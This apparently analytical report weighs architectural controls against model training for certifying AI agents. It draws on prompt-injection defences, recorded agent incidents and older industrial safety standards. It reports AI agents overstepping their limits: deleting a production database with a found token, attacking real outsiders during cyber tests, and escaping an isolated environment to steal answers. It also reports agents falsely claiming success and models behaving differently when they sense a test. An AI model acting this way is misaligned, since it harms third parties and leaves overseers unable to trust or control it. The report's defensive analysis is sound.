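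Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any group of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Certifying each agent separately would therefore not certify the group. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the attacks succeeded against this version on any of the five models.

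CaMeL's benefit is harder to see with newer models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 withstood every attack in the benchmark, and Claude Fable 5 failed only 1.5% of the time. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, and point to large-scale adaptive testing that broke every leading model tested. A well-trained model and an isolated one get the same score on the benchmark, but the isolated one can be expected to resist new attacks better because an attacker cannot add steps to the program the privileged model wrote.

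This protection makes agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Separating the channels lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point. Part of the loss occurs because the privileged model must write its program before seeing the results it will handle.

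CaMeL also fits the refund desk less well than the office, because it treats the user's request as trusted, and at the refund desk the user may be the fraudster. The shop could treat customers' messages as untrusted data, but then the privileged model would have to write its program without access to the customer's request. The shop would probably have to write a few fixed procedures, such as one for refunds and one for exchanges, and let the quarantined model choose between them.

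### Permissions that follow the task

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, checks each tool call an ordinary agent makes against a list of permissions. An AI model writes the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the task proceeds. For example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. Once it has read the list, it needs permission to read other emails and post a summary.

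An attacker can exploit the same process to gain permissions, so Progent sends every proposed change to a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If the new list allows no call that the old one blocked, the change takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval, either from a person or from an automatic setting. This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval.

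On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the share of completed tasks about the same, even though the researchers set it to approve every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial list and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

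*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, that people make mistakes writing them, and that hostile tool results may lead the system to relax its own rules. The approval step addresses the last objection only if someone actually reviews the request. The solver can detect that a change adds permissions, but it cannot determine whether the task needs them.

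*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets people write the rules directly. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For example, one rule triggers before a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also respond by asking an AI model to reconsider the action, which turns a deterministic rule into a statistical control.

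In tests with simulated household robots, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. Without the rules, the robot had carried out 79% of the breakage tasks. The share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules in place. But the researchers knew the benchmark's hazards when they wrote the rules, and a shop doesn't have a list of what its customers will try.

Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, did worse. About 96% of the robot actions they blocked were unsafe, but they blocked only 71% of all unsafe actions. One rule did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. Another banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a houseplant. A current model would probably write better rules, but an assessor would still have to check them, because a gate will reliably enforce even a bad rule.

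### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a developer can apply before building anything. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of three things in one session: exposure to messages that could be hostile, access to something valuable, and a way to send it out. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval, because the worst prompt injections depend on all three. The developer of an email assistant could remove one by accepting only messages from trusted senders, keeping the assistant away from the real inbox, or having a person check each outgoing message.

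The refund agent has all three properties, because it reads strangers' messages, looks up customer records and pays out money. The shop can't remove the first two. It could restrict the third by sending refunds only to the original card and replies only to the address on file. It's debatable whether that satisfies the rule, since a refund to the original card still changes something. Meta accepts such restrictions in its examples but doesn't define how tight they must be, so a certifier who adopted the rule would have to set that limit.

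Meta also says that following the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, or against a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

### What a proof about code leaves open

Even a well-chosen rule can fail if the software that enforces it has a bug. Formal verification addresses this by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined range. It used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

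Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) suggests that this is changing. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that had gone undetected for years. People don't have to trust Claude to trust the proofs because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones.

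EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This matters because an attacker can sometimes use a memory error to take over a program, including the policy gate meant to stop the attack.

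But a gate that never crashes can still approve a payment that the policy forbids. To rule that out, someone has to write the policy as a mathematical statement and prove that the gate follows it, as Sankar and colleagues did with LEANGUARD. Suppose the shop's rule allows refunds to any card on the customer's profile, and a fraudster has just added a card to a stolen account. A gate proven to follow this rule would approve the refund, and the proof would still be valid because it shows only that the code matches the rule. A person who understands fraud has to judge whether the rule is right.

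If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, certifiers could reasonably ask for them on payment gates and other small, critical components. Assessors would then focus more on checking the rules and the accuracy of the records, and on looking for ways to reach the money that bypass the gate.

### The case for crediting architecture

The best argument for giving architectural controls more credit is that a good one also protects against attacks nobody has tested. A persistent attacker's chance of getting past refusal training grows with each attempt, but if a payment tool has no destination field, repeated attempts to divert a refund don't improve the attacker's chances.

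Tests of an architectural control, such as a spending cap enforced by a payment tool, are easier to trust than tests of refusal training. A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, but the cap works the same way whether or not it is being tested. The results also stay valid for longer, because a new model release does not change the payment tool.

Architectural controls can also limit a loss when other safeguards fail. An insurer can use the cap of $10,000 a day as the maximum for one kind of loss, without estimating how often the model misbehaves. A refusal rate alone doesn't set a maximum, because the one failure in 100,000 might involve the largest payment the agent can make.

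This argument applies fully only to deterministic controls over actions that someone can define exactly. CaMeL nearly qualifies in how it chooses actions, but its data rules need as much care as any other policy. AI filters don't qualify, and human approval qualifies only to the extent that reviewers pay attention.

Human approval is limited by reviewers' time and attention. If the refund desk handles 2,000 refunds a day and each approval takes a minute, the shop needs more than 33 hours of staff time a day. Reviewers will either fall behind or start approving refunds without checking them. Requiring approval only for the largest or most unusual refunds helps, but the threshold may rise over time. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that relaxed their agents' confirmation requirements step by step, until a system with the powers of a high-risk deployment still had the oversight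 designed for a cautious pilot. An assessor who credits approval should look at how many requests each reviewer gets, how long they spend on each and how often they refuse.

According to OpenAI, controls that make legitimate work difficult can also push people towards less governed alternatives. If the refund agent keeps rejecting honest customers whose old cards have expired, staff may start issuing those refunds by hand from a manager's account, bypassing the gate. A certifier should therefore ask how many legitimate tasks the controls block as well as how many attacks they stop.

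Harmful actions that the rules permit are a deeper problem, because better code and more careful reviewers do not prevent them. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could divide a harmful goal into steps that each satisfy the rules, and compares this to a doctor who writes a correct prescription for an illegitimate purpose. At the refund desk, a dishonest customer could persuade the agent that a parcel was lost in the post. The refund would go to the original card, stay under the cap and pass every check in the gate. The payment tool deserves nearly full credit for preventing diverted refunds, but none for preventing this fraud unless the shop can also give the gate reliable delivery records.

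## What recorded agent failures show about each safeguard

In 2026 several companies and one government institute published accounts of AI agents that damaged real systems or tried to. For each case, an assessor can ask what the agent did, what its permissions allowed, which safeguard was missing or failed, and which one would have prevented or limited the damage.

### A coding agent with too much access

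PocketOS supplies booking and payment software to car rental firms. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live production database. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, wiped both the database and its volume-level backups with a single API call to the hosting company. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

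The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the agent used a token it had found, and that the company hadn't realised the token allowed this. It also reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. So the agent's permissions covered the deletion, although nobody had asked for it.

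A token that worked only in staging would have made the deletion impossible. Requiring a person to approve every deletion would probably have stopped it too, and backups under a separate login would have shortened the outage. A more careful model might have stopped and asked. But PocketOS could have checked in advance what the token could do, whereas it could not have learned from any published score whether Opus 4.6 would stop at this particular mismatch. A prompt injection score would not have helped, since nobody attacked the agent.

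### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the exercise during ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

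AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which means they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules.

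Cutting the network connection would have contained the agent no matter how it behaved. In a later post, AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. But a complete cut would also have kept the agent from downloading its tools. A site that offers downloads may also accept posts, so a workable limit would have had to let the agent read from such a site but not write to it.

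The other safeguards worked late or by luck. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI concedes that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run with simulated tools to find out how much the model was to blame. They took the summary of its work that the model had written before the attack and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run with 16 such additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

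When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the situation described in the heavily edited summary, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A certifier who interviewed the model would have recorded the right answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed the same gap between what they said and what they did, and only Opus 5.5 never attacked.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 new simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to see why a model held back when it did.

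| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
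| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The drop among Claude models, from 60% to almost zero, is the best evidence in these cases that the model's own behaviour can earn credit. This evidence has a serious weakness, because the newer Claude models also recognised the exercise as an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from noticing the test.

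The two zeros in the table also have different causes. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it judged the attack wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more skilled model with GPT-5.5's attitude would be dangerous, and OpenAI's later models did attack more.

Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have treated the attacks as harmless for that reason, although they were still outside its task. The ranking reverses the one in OpenAI's own test of whether models exceed their limits, where Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor with only the developer's figures might have chosen the wrong model for security work.

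An AI monitor that relies on a model's account of its own actions can also fail at the same time as the model. In the replays, Mythos 5 often justified its attack by asserting that the maintainer was simulated, on evidence as weak as a settings file for an AI coding tool, which many human developers have. Anthropic found that, in one of its own incidents, its offline monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made the actions look legitimate.

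### Isolation that failed

OpenAI's case is the most awkward for supporters of architectural controls, because the agent got through a control that was in place. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nolan (2026) reports that they exploited a previously unknown flaw. According to Willison (2026), the model was taking a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions.

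A second barrier, such as a network block outside the test environment, or a model that treated stealing the answers as off limits might have prevented this failure. The case also weakens the claim that an architectural control works equally well whichever model it restrains. That claim is nearly true of a payment tool with no destination field, because the tool has so little in it to break. But an isolated test environment is a large piece of software, and its strength depends on how good the agent inside is at finding flaws. An assessor who credits this kind of isolation should reconsider the credit when a more capable model arrives.

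OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth incident and traced all four to tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

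Here people had specified the right control, isolation, and believed that it was working. One attempt to reach an outside website before the runs would have exposed the mistake. Without isolation, the outcome depended on the model. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. In another incident, an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. People who want certification to credit model behaviour have this kind of safeguard in mind, one that may still work when the others are set up wrongly.

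Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. That is plausible, but the incidents can't confirm it because Anthropic had switched those safeguards off for the tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents at Meta and Google as further evidence that models from several companies attack real targets. The Meta incident, disclosed in August, happened during an outside party's cybersecurity test of the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model.

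### The hijacked tool at Binance

Human attackers carried out the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and using an AI tool was only one of their steps. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) summarises the company's preliminary findings. The attackers staged a fake recruitment process, and an engineer downloaded a malicious coding test. They moved between developers' devices until they reached a service that authorises withdrawals, then took about $6.34 billion. The findings do not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

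EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets. Better refusal training would probably have made little difference. An attacker working from an engineer's computer looks like the engineer, so a model that ranks instructions by source would still have given the attacker's instructions high priority.

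Tighter permissions for the tool might have slowed the attackers, but a limit on withdrawals would have mattered far more. Binance's *Security Incident Update* reports no evidence that the wallets' private keys leaked, so the attackers apparently withdrew the money through a service that could already send it. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the withdrawals lasted nearly four hours. A cap of $100 million an hour, set where the attackers could not change it, would have limited the loss to about $400 million in that time.

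Such a cap has nothing to do with AI, and a certificate for the AI tool might not have mentioned it. An assessor who looked only at what the tool could do directly would have missed the largest part of the risk, which was in the systems someone could reach through it.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Companies publish their failures selectively, so a study in which researchers deliberately looked for failures is useful. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on isolated virtual machines, four running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat channel, memory that lasted between conversations and unrestricted shell access, which let them run any command on their machines. They could also rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried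 to make them fail.

The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and accepted false identities. Ordinary limits on the agents would have prevented or reduced much of this. For example, a system can verify who is giving an order instead of relying on the name in a chat window.

Limits would have done less about agents' false reports of success. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An owner who believes such a report may leave confidential data exposed.

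One failure shows that a badly chosen limit can backfire. In a dispute over confidential information, an agent with no tool for deleting emails disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the information was gone. The missing tool did little to restrain the agent because it still had a command line.

Shapira and colleagues also report attempts that failed. For instance, agents refused to help fake the sender of an email and rejected some attempts at manipulation. Their tools were unrestricted, so these refusals seem to have come from the model's training.

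The study can't be used to estimate how often these failures happen. It was exploratory, and a single counterexample was enough to show that a failure was possible. All six agents had broad access, so there is no restricted group to compare them with. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the results are a poor guide to agents that work alone for long periods. Opus 4.6 is also several releases old.

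### What incidents cannot show

Incidents can show that a safeguard fails in a particular way, but not how often, and an assessor needs the failure rate to calculate credit. When a policy gate blocks a bad deletion, the only trace is a line in a private log, and a model's decision not to delete something may leave no trace. Public records therefore contain failures of both safeguards but very few successes, and the model's successes are harder to find than the gate's.

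Many failures also go unnoticed. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which staff found only while gathering records for an outside reviewer. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Few businesses that use agents could search their records on that scale or would have reason to publish the result.

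Even a complete count of failures would not give a failure rate without the number of agents that could have failed. Nobody knows how many coding agents can reach a token that deletes a production database, so the PocketOS case gives no rate. Tests do record the total number of runs, but their rates vary widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. The incidents in Anthropic's first disclosure involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The second figure covers many models and tasks, and the two investigations did not count the same things. Neither figure is a sensible estimate for an agent in a shop, and both come from tests without the usual cyber safeguards.

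The causes of these failures are also uncertain, because people work them out afterwards, sometimes from the agent's own explanation. The Verge warns readers about this in the PocketOS case, where part of the account came from the chatbot. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misread task, in a summary labelled "AI generated". AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) focuses on the agent's failure to stop and ask a person, while Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* points mainly to the powerful token and the host's security flaws. These accounts are compatible, but someone who read only one could blame only the model or only the permissions.

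Who investigates an incident also affects which cause gets attention. Customers such as PocketOS can restrict their tokens but can't retrain Claude, so they will tend to recommend tighter permissions whatever the model did wrong. AISI also began with network controls and monitoring, which it could change itself. Its findings about the model came almost three months later and required access to the model's full reasoning, which a customer or insurer would not normally have.

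## How older safety regimes give credit to protective layers

Engineers in older fields also lack good data on failure rates. Refinery explosions and plane crashes are too rare for engineers to measure how well each safeguard works from accident records alone, but someone still has to decide whether a plant may run or an aircraft may fly. The process industry, makers of electronic safety systems, medical device manufacturers and aviation regulators have all written rules for how much credit a separate safeguard gets.

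### Layers of protection in a refinery

Companies that run refineries and chemical plants use a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* (2013) places LOPA between purely qualitative reviews and more quantitative methods and describes its results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

A LOPA team looks at one accident at a time. Suppose a petrol tank could overflow while a pipeline is filling it, and the team expects the level control to fail once in ten years. An alarm then gives an operator time to close a valve, which the team assumes will fail one time in ten. Behind the alarm is a trip, which has its own sensor, shuts the valve automatically and fails one time in a hundred. The tank would then overflow at a rate of

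0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. If the company will accept an overflow only once in 20,000 years, it needs a better trip or another layer.

This multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm and the trip share a sensor, a stuck sensor disables both. LOPA therefore gives credit only to independent protection layers, safeguards that can stop the accident regardless of what caused it or which other safeguards have failed. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, says such a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable. The trip is effective if it can close the valve before the petrol reaches the top, and auditable if an inspector can check from tests and records that it still works. Primatech adds that a safeguard can qualify for one accident but not another. The trip, for example, does nothing about a leaking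 pipe.

The tests matter in practice. In 2005 petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. Neither the tank's gauge nor its separate high-level switch worked. HSE, the British safety regulator, later studied how operators of fuel storage sites carried out layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Fearnley of Jacobs Consultancy warns that many early LOPA studies counted layers and assumed credit that would not be accepted today.

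### The cap on the ordinary control system

LOPA teams often argue about how much credit to give the plant's ordinary control system. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, caps that credit at a tenfold risk reduction, even though the control system keeps the tank at the right level all day and so probably prevents far more overflows than the trip does. Kenexis, an engineering firm, explains in a podcast that the control system can appear at most twice in any one accident scenario. If its failure starts the accident, only one other function of the control system can count as a layer, and that function must be independent of the part that failed. A spare controller on hot standby doesn't count as redundancy.

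The standard also limits how reliable a company may assume its control system is. According to Kenexis, the lowest dangerous failure rate a company may claim is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years. To claim a lower rate, the company has to build and manage the control system as a safety system. If instruments and controls together have to reduce a risk by a factor of 10,000 or more, the company must do further analysis. Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* describes this requirement as a push towards inherently safer designs and more varied safeguards.

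In an AI agent, the model is most like the ordinary control system, because it does the work and usually does it properly. A similar cap would give refusal training some credit, but not in proportion to its test scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79% against indirect injection, which means it reduced risk by a factor of nearly 480 on that test. The cap would credit it with a factor of ten.

The limit on counting the control system twice is just as relevant. When a fraudster's message starts an incident, the model's refusal is a layer that can stop it. At PocketOS, nobody attacked the agent. The model's own mistake started the incident, so an assessor can't count the same judgement as a safeguard against it.

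### Integrity levels and the evidence behind them

The factor of 100 for the trip also needs evidence. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, separates what a safety function must do from the probability that it will do it satisfactorily. The SIL covers the probability, so a trip that reliably closes the wrong valve could have a low failure rate and provide no protection.

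| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Independent department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Independent organisation |

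Engineers use the probability of failure on demand for safeguards that are needed less than once a year, which PR electronics lists as "low demand". For safeguards needed more often, they use the hourly failure rate. A policy gate that checks every refund belongs in the second group.

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the required probability of failure in the low-demand case as h/d, where h is the accident rate the company will accept and d is how often the safeguard is needed. The tank needs its trip only when the level control and the alarm have both failed, which happens once in 100 years. If the company accepts one overflow in 20,000 years, h/d is 0.00005/0.01, or 0.005. The trip may fail one in every 200 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2.

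Whether the trip achieves this depends heavily on testing, because a fault can stay hidden until someone tests the trip or needs it. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ and technicians test every T hours, a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the probability that the trip fails when needed is roughly λT/2. With one hidden fault per million hours and a yearly test, that probability is 0.0044, which is just good enough.

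*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a workshop on this kind of calculation, covers two complications that can spoil the result. One is imperfect testing. If the yearly test finds only 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden for the trip's 20-year life, the probability of failure rises to about 0.013 and the trip drops to SIL 1 with no change in hardware.

One fault can also disable several safeguards, which is called common cause failure. If two identical trips failed independently, the chance of both failing would be about 1 in 39,000. If 5% of faults affect both, perhaps because the same technician miscalibrated them, the chance rises to about 1 in 4,000. Two AI filters built on the same base model could share far more than 5% of their blind spots.

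ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, says that besides the calculated number, an assessor must consider architectural constraints, which concern how the hardware copes with faults, and systematic capability, which concerns mistakes in design. Software errors fall under systematic capability because they don't occur at random. A program with a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time. IEC 61508 therefore relies mainly on rigorous development methods for software, and at SIL 4 it highly recommends formal methods.

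A policy gate's code doesn't wear out, so a certifier would learn more from how the developers wrote and checked its rules than from a failure rate.

### Medical devices: safe design before warnings

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, ranks safeguards by preference. A manufacturer should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then use warnings and training. For a pump that delivers a painkiller, a reservoir too small to hold a lethal dose would be safe design, a valve that closes when the flow is too fast would be a protective measure, and a label telling nurses to check the settings would be a warning.

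For the refund agent, the payment tool with no destination field is safe design, the policy gate is a protective measure, and a written reminder for staff to watch for odd refunds is a warning. Refusal training is harder to classify. It seems closer to a protective measure with a failure rate than to safe design, because a trained model can still request the forbidden payment, whereas the small reservoir cannot deliver the lethal dose. A developer could still call it safe design because it changes the model itself.

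IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, goes further and lets safeguards outside the software reduce the work required on it. The standard sorts software into three classes by the harm it could cause. MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?* describes class A as software whose failure can't injure anyone and class B as software that could cause a non-serious injury. Class C covers software that could cause death or serious injury.

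IEC's 2015 *Amendment 1* made this classification depend on risk. The manufacturer assumes the software will fail with a probability of 1, then considers the controls outside it. If those controls keep the risk acceptable, the software can be class A, even if its failure would be deadly without them. For the painkiller pump, a mechanical valve could move the dosing software from class C to class A. The manufacturer would then need much less evidence about the software. For instance, only class C software needs a detailed design for every unit.

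Manufacturers tend to overlook that the assumption of certain failure only determines the software's safety class, according to Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy. It isn't an estimate of how often the software fails. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, with its 2015 amendment, was still current in July 2026, and Johner Institute says the second edition may not appear until 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft replaces the three classes with two levels, the stricter of which covers today's classes B and C.

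Of the four regimes, this one gives the most direct support for crediting architecture over training. A certifier could assume that the model will attempt the worst action its tools allow, check whether external controls keep the damage acceptable, and require less testing of the model if they do. The reduced testing would be justified only while those controls stayed in place.

### Aviation: a simple monitor for a complex function

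Aircraft software normally has to be traceable, line by line, to a requirement. A neural network can't meet that condition because nobody wrote its behaviour down. Aviation addresses this with runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified system monitors the complex one and takes over when it misbehaves. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep that behaviour from affecting safety.

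The main standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), known as F3269. Its architecture surrounds the unverified function with four verified parts. An input manager checks the incoming data, and a safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with limits set during design. When the aircraft reaches a trigger point, a switch disconnects the unverified function and hands control to a recovery function. The trigger has to come early enough for the recovery to work, for example before a drone crosses the boundary of its permitted area.

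*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind the 2021 edition of the standard. It describes a cargo drone built by the German Aerospace Center that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, before it can reach people on the ground.

They also give two conditions that an assessor of AI agents could copy. First, the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own, so a monitor with less assurance earns no credit. Second, at every point where the complex function operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to build it or prohibit operation at that point.

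F3269 is also meant to let a manufacturer upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. That would be attractive for AI agents, whose models change every few months. However, a new AI model might be better at defeating its monitor than the previous one, which is not a problem with upgrades to an aircraft's autopilot.

Regulators are more cautious than the standard's drafters. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, lists runtime assurance as a research topic. One of its open questions is why the secondary system should be only a backup if it can guarantee safe performance. Part of an answer, from Nagarajan and colleagues, is that a recovery function may perform less well than the primary system as long as it is safe. If a drone's backup can only land it safely, the drone still needs its primary system to deliver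 parcels. Similarly, a shop could fall back on a fixed refund form, but it would still need the agent for customers whose requests don't fit the form.

Under March 2024 guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, a backup can make up for gaps in explaining a machine learning system or in assuring how it learned, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. EASA also planned at first to refuse applications with machine learning in the most critical functions. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) is more lenient about AI tools used by approved aviation organisations. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Guidance for systems that work with a person at a distance, or with nobody present, is still a proposal, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until August.

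Aviation researchers are also still working on assurance for the learned part. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work that would give partial credit for any assurance already done on the complex function. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence. A month later, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) set out a structured safety argument for a learned system at aviation's highest level of criticality.

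### How far the comparison holds

The regimes differ in detail, but all of them credit a barrier outside the complicated part of a system only if it is independent of that part, testable, and able to stop the specific accident in question. The payment tool with no destination field meets these conditions for diverted refunds, because the agent cannot choose where the money goes. A gate whose rules the agent can edit fails because it is not independent of the agent. A spending cap fails for an agent that lies to customers, because it cannot prevent the lies.

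The rule is easier to apply to agents in one respect. Overfilling a petrol tank to test its trip is dangerous, but a certifier can attempt thousands of forbidden refunds on a copy of the shop's system in an afternoon.

Attackers are a bigger difficulty. LOPA multiplies failure rates on the assumption that a stuck level control has no connection with a broken trip. A fraudster who knows about both the model and the filter will look for one message that gets past both, so multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk. Kenexis reports that IEC 61511, a process-industry standard, has covered deliberate attacks since 2016 through a separate security risk assessment. Agents face attacks in ordinary operation, so an assessor can't leave them to a separate document.

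An AI agent may also work against the barrier, whereas a level controller doesn't search for another way to fill the tank when the trip closes the valve. OpenAI's models found a way out of their isolated test environment, and PocketOS's agent found a token that nobody had meant it to use. For AI agents, independence therefore has to mean that the agent and the safeguard don't share a sensor and that the agent can't reach, change or persuade the safeguard.

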